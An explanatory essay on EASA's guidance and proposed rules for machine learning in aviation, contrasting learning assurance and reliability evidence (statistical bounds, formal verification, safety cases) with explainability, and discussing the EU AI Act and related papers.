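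According to EASA, the main difficulty is showing that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it has never seen and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. Formal verification is most useful for robustness, but a proof must specify the conditions it covers. For this purpose, EASA asks developers to define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions that the machine-learning component has to handle.

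EASA also limits where neural networks can be used. Each item of airborne software or hardware has a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 2, EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. It set these limits because nobody has yet settled what evidence would meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Even a very clear explanation of a level A neural flight controller would therefore not get it approved.

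Issue 2 left reinforcement learning for a later update. It covers the method used to train the ACAS Xu networks, which learned to reproduce a table, but not the methods used to train most of the controllers that learned by trial and error in simulation.

### Evidence for one objective of each kind

One of the concept paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system, which uses a camera to help guide an aircraft to the runway. Suppose a neural network estimates the runway's position, and an estimate that is too far off counts as a failure.

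Objective LM-04 in the concept paper concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how badly a model can perform on new data. The simplest evidence is a large test on images that the developers have never used. If the network fails on a share e of n independent images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

true failure probability ≤ e + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 images, a failure rate of 1% and δ = 1%, the bound is about 2.5%, or 1.5 percentage points above the failure rate. Reducing that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 2.3 million images.

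The test images must also be independent of each other and appear in the same proportions as in real flights. Ten thousand frames from one approach are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than the formula suggests. A verifier could also prove that the estimate moves by no more than a few metres when the brightness changes within a stated range. That would support the robustness claim but not replace the test.

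One aim of operational explainability is to help the crew anticipate the system's behaviour. Suppose the display shows where the network places the runway and how certain it is. To test whether this helps, developers could have pilots fly approaches in a simulator, including some where the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, and measure how often and how quickly the pilots notice. Half of the pilots should fly without the explanation. Wang and colleagues' study of steering rules lacked this comparison.

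A pilot can't tell from a failure bound of 2.5% whether the current estimate on the screen is wrong. And even if a crew catches every error in the simulator, that isn't evidence of how often the network will be wrong in fog.

### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not binding. EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, quotes the agency's hope for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable", which treats reliability and understandability as two properties.

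The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2024 to 2027 as the dates for this phase.

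In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to read an explanation during the flight, explanations would serve only engineers, authorities and investigators, and passengers would depend even more on assurance.

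The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which draws on EASA's framework, also lists learning assurance and AI explainability as separate building blocks.

The EU's AI Act, a law that covers many industries, uses "interpret" more narrowly. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An airline could interpret "runway 800 metres ahead, low confidence" correctly without knowing how the network arrived at it. EASA's definition also covers how the system produces its results. The Act deals with accuracy and robustness in a different article, so it also separates reliability from interpretation.

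These requirements apply to aviation mostly indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others. In September 2026, a company that wanted to put a neural network in a cockpit therefore had EASA's definitions but no final specifications.

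### A safety case with two measures

Engineers often argue for approval with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, the 2020 paper that listed interpretability separately from reliability, also gives each property its own formula. Let p(x) be the probability that the input x comes up in operation. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false:

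failure probability = Σₓ [the network is wrong about x] · p(x)

interpretability = Σₓ [the explanation for x agrees with a person's] · p(x)

In a hypothetical example, a network checks camera images for aircraft on a runway, and a heat map shows which part of each image the network relied on.

| Conditions | Share of images | Is the network right? | Does the heat map match a person's explanation? |
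|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | yes | yes |
| Dusk | 9% | yes | no, it highlights the trees |
| Fog | 1% | no | yes, it highlights the runway |

The failure probability is 1% and the interpretability is 91%. Training the network on more images of fog could reduce the failure probability without changing the interpretability.

The safety case combines two sources of evidence for reliability. Work done before deployment, including formal verification, gives the assessor some initial confidence, and failure-free operation then increases it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and the requirement is only 1 in 1,000. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the worst case that fits this belief. It puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. The chance of 5,000 successes in a row is then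 about 61% in the good case and 0.7% in the bad one. If all 5,000 succeed, the assessor's confidence that the network meets the requirement rises to:

(0.9 × 0.61) / (0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.007) ≈ 99.9%

The initial 90% is harder to justify. The paper illustrates this with a line of possible inputs. Around each test input, a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within some distance. If these stretches cover 99.9% of the line and inputs are spread evenly along it, the failure probability is at most 0.1%, provided the correct answer is also constant within each stretch. Coverage becomes much harder with more input variables. A box that spans half the range of each of 100 variables fills less than one part in 10²⁹ of the space, and a camera image has far more than 100 pixels.

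The paper suggests similar steps for interpretability, starting with a proof that explanations don't change much between similar inputs. But it leaves this part of the safety case undeveloped, and its measure is seriously flawed because it scores explanations on whether they agree with people, not on whether they match the network. In the example, a program that ignored the network and always highlighted the runway would score 100%. The heat map at dusk lowers the score, even though it may be an accurate warning that the network relies on the trees.

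Both formulas also treat each input as a separate event, which suits a classifier that makes one classification at a time. For systems in continuous use, such as flight control software, the paper notes that engineers normally measure failures per unit of time instead.

### Interpretability as obedience to physics

*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) likewise discusses robustness, safety verification and interpretability as three open issues. It reviews networks that model a plant so that a conventional controller can use the model to plan its actions.

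For safety verification, they describe a statistical method. Engineers run the network from randomly chosen starting states with randomly chosen inputs, and find the smallest region of a given shape that contains all the outputs. They then check that this region lies within the safe one. To be confident, except with probability β, that a new run leaves the region with a probability below ε, they need this many runs:

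S ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, 2,964 runs are enough. The result applies to the network's model of the plant, and is weak evidence about the plant itself if that model is poor.

On interpretability, they begin with the familiar definition about explanations that people can understand. They then write that in science and engineering, the requirement mainly comes down to consistency with known physical laws. They demonstrate this on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator:

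- Each vessel has its own small network, and the networks exchange information only where the vessels are connected.
- The output function keeps two of the concentrations in each vessel between 0 and 1.
- Training penalises the model whenever these two add up to more than 1, because the third concentration would then have to be negative.

On a test sequence, the improved network's average fit to the true values was 83%, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Both have 30 units in total, so the improved network is hardly easier to read neuron by neuron, but an engineer can tell which part of it models which vessel.

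The review separates the terms more clearly in its headings than in its content. Like Rudin's physically constrained models, the chemical-plant network fits both families of definitions, because the form of its output function guarantees that a concentration stays between 0 and 1. Bonassi and colleagues also note that a training penalty for instability can count as building in physical knowledge, so the same penalty belongs under both robustness and interpretability.

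### The argument for separate terms

EASA distinguishes the kinds of explanation because people in different roles have different needs. A pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to follow advice, while an investigator may spend months on a single flight. Details about a model's inner workings that help a developer could be useless to a pilot.

The same reasoning supports keeping explanation apart from assurance, because each needs different evidence and different fixes. If pilots misread a display, the developers can change the display or the pilots' training, but if the network fails in fog, they need better data or a limit on when crews may use it. An authority that reported only "not interpretable enough" would not tell the developers which problem it had found.

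With separate terms, an authority can also acknowledge that one property is missing and compensate for it. EASA has a building block for the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the black box. One example of a compensating measure is the emergency brake that took over from Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control network at very short distances.

When the duties are separate, though, each can become a form that a different department fills in. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that its themes are most useful "considered together, rather than as separate checklists".

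### Can an approver judge a proof without understanding?

A critic of separation can go further and argue that assurance depends on understanding. A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so an approver who can't understand the specification can't tell whether the proof matters. With the ACAS Xu networks, someone had to calculate the closing speed to see that the alert that Reluplex guarantees would come too late.

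This is a good objection to any authority that would accept a "verified" stamp without reading further. But the approver needs to understand the specification and the plant model, not the network. On the toy plant, |x + π(x)| ≤ 1.5 is the right condition however complicated π is. So the objection shows that specifications have to be readable, not that the network must be interpretable in the explanation-centred sense. Neither of EASA's two definitions directly requires readable specifications.

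The objection is stronger for networks that process camera images. A runway is as hard to define in pixels as a lane, so a set of example images serves as part of the specification. The 2020 safety case describes such a dataset as at best an incomplete description of the problem. An approver can't look through a million images and notice what is missing. Finding out that the network relies on trees at dusk might reveal that the dataset has too few airports without trees. In that case, explaining the network helps check the specification, so the two duties are hard to separate.

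*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on deriving a network's requirements from an aircraft's operating conditions. If developers can't trace the requirements back to those conditions, an approver will struggle to do so too.

EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise and access they need, what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. Checking a proof is relatively easy to delegate, since another verification program can repeat it, but judging the proof's assumptions is harder to leave to software. In the proofs for VerticalCAS, for example, someone who knows how pilots behave has to decide whether pilots would respond to an advisory as quickly as the plant model assumes.
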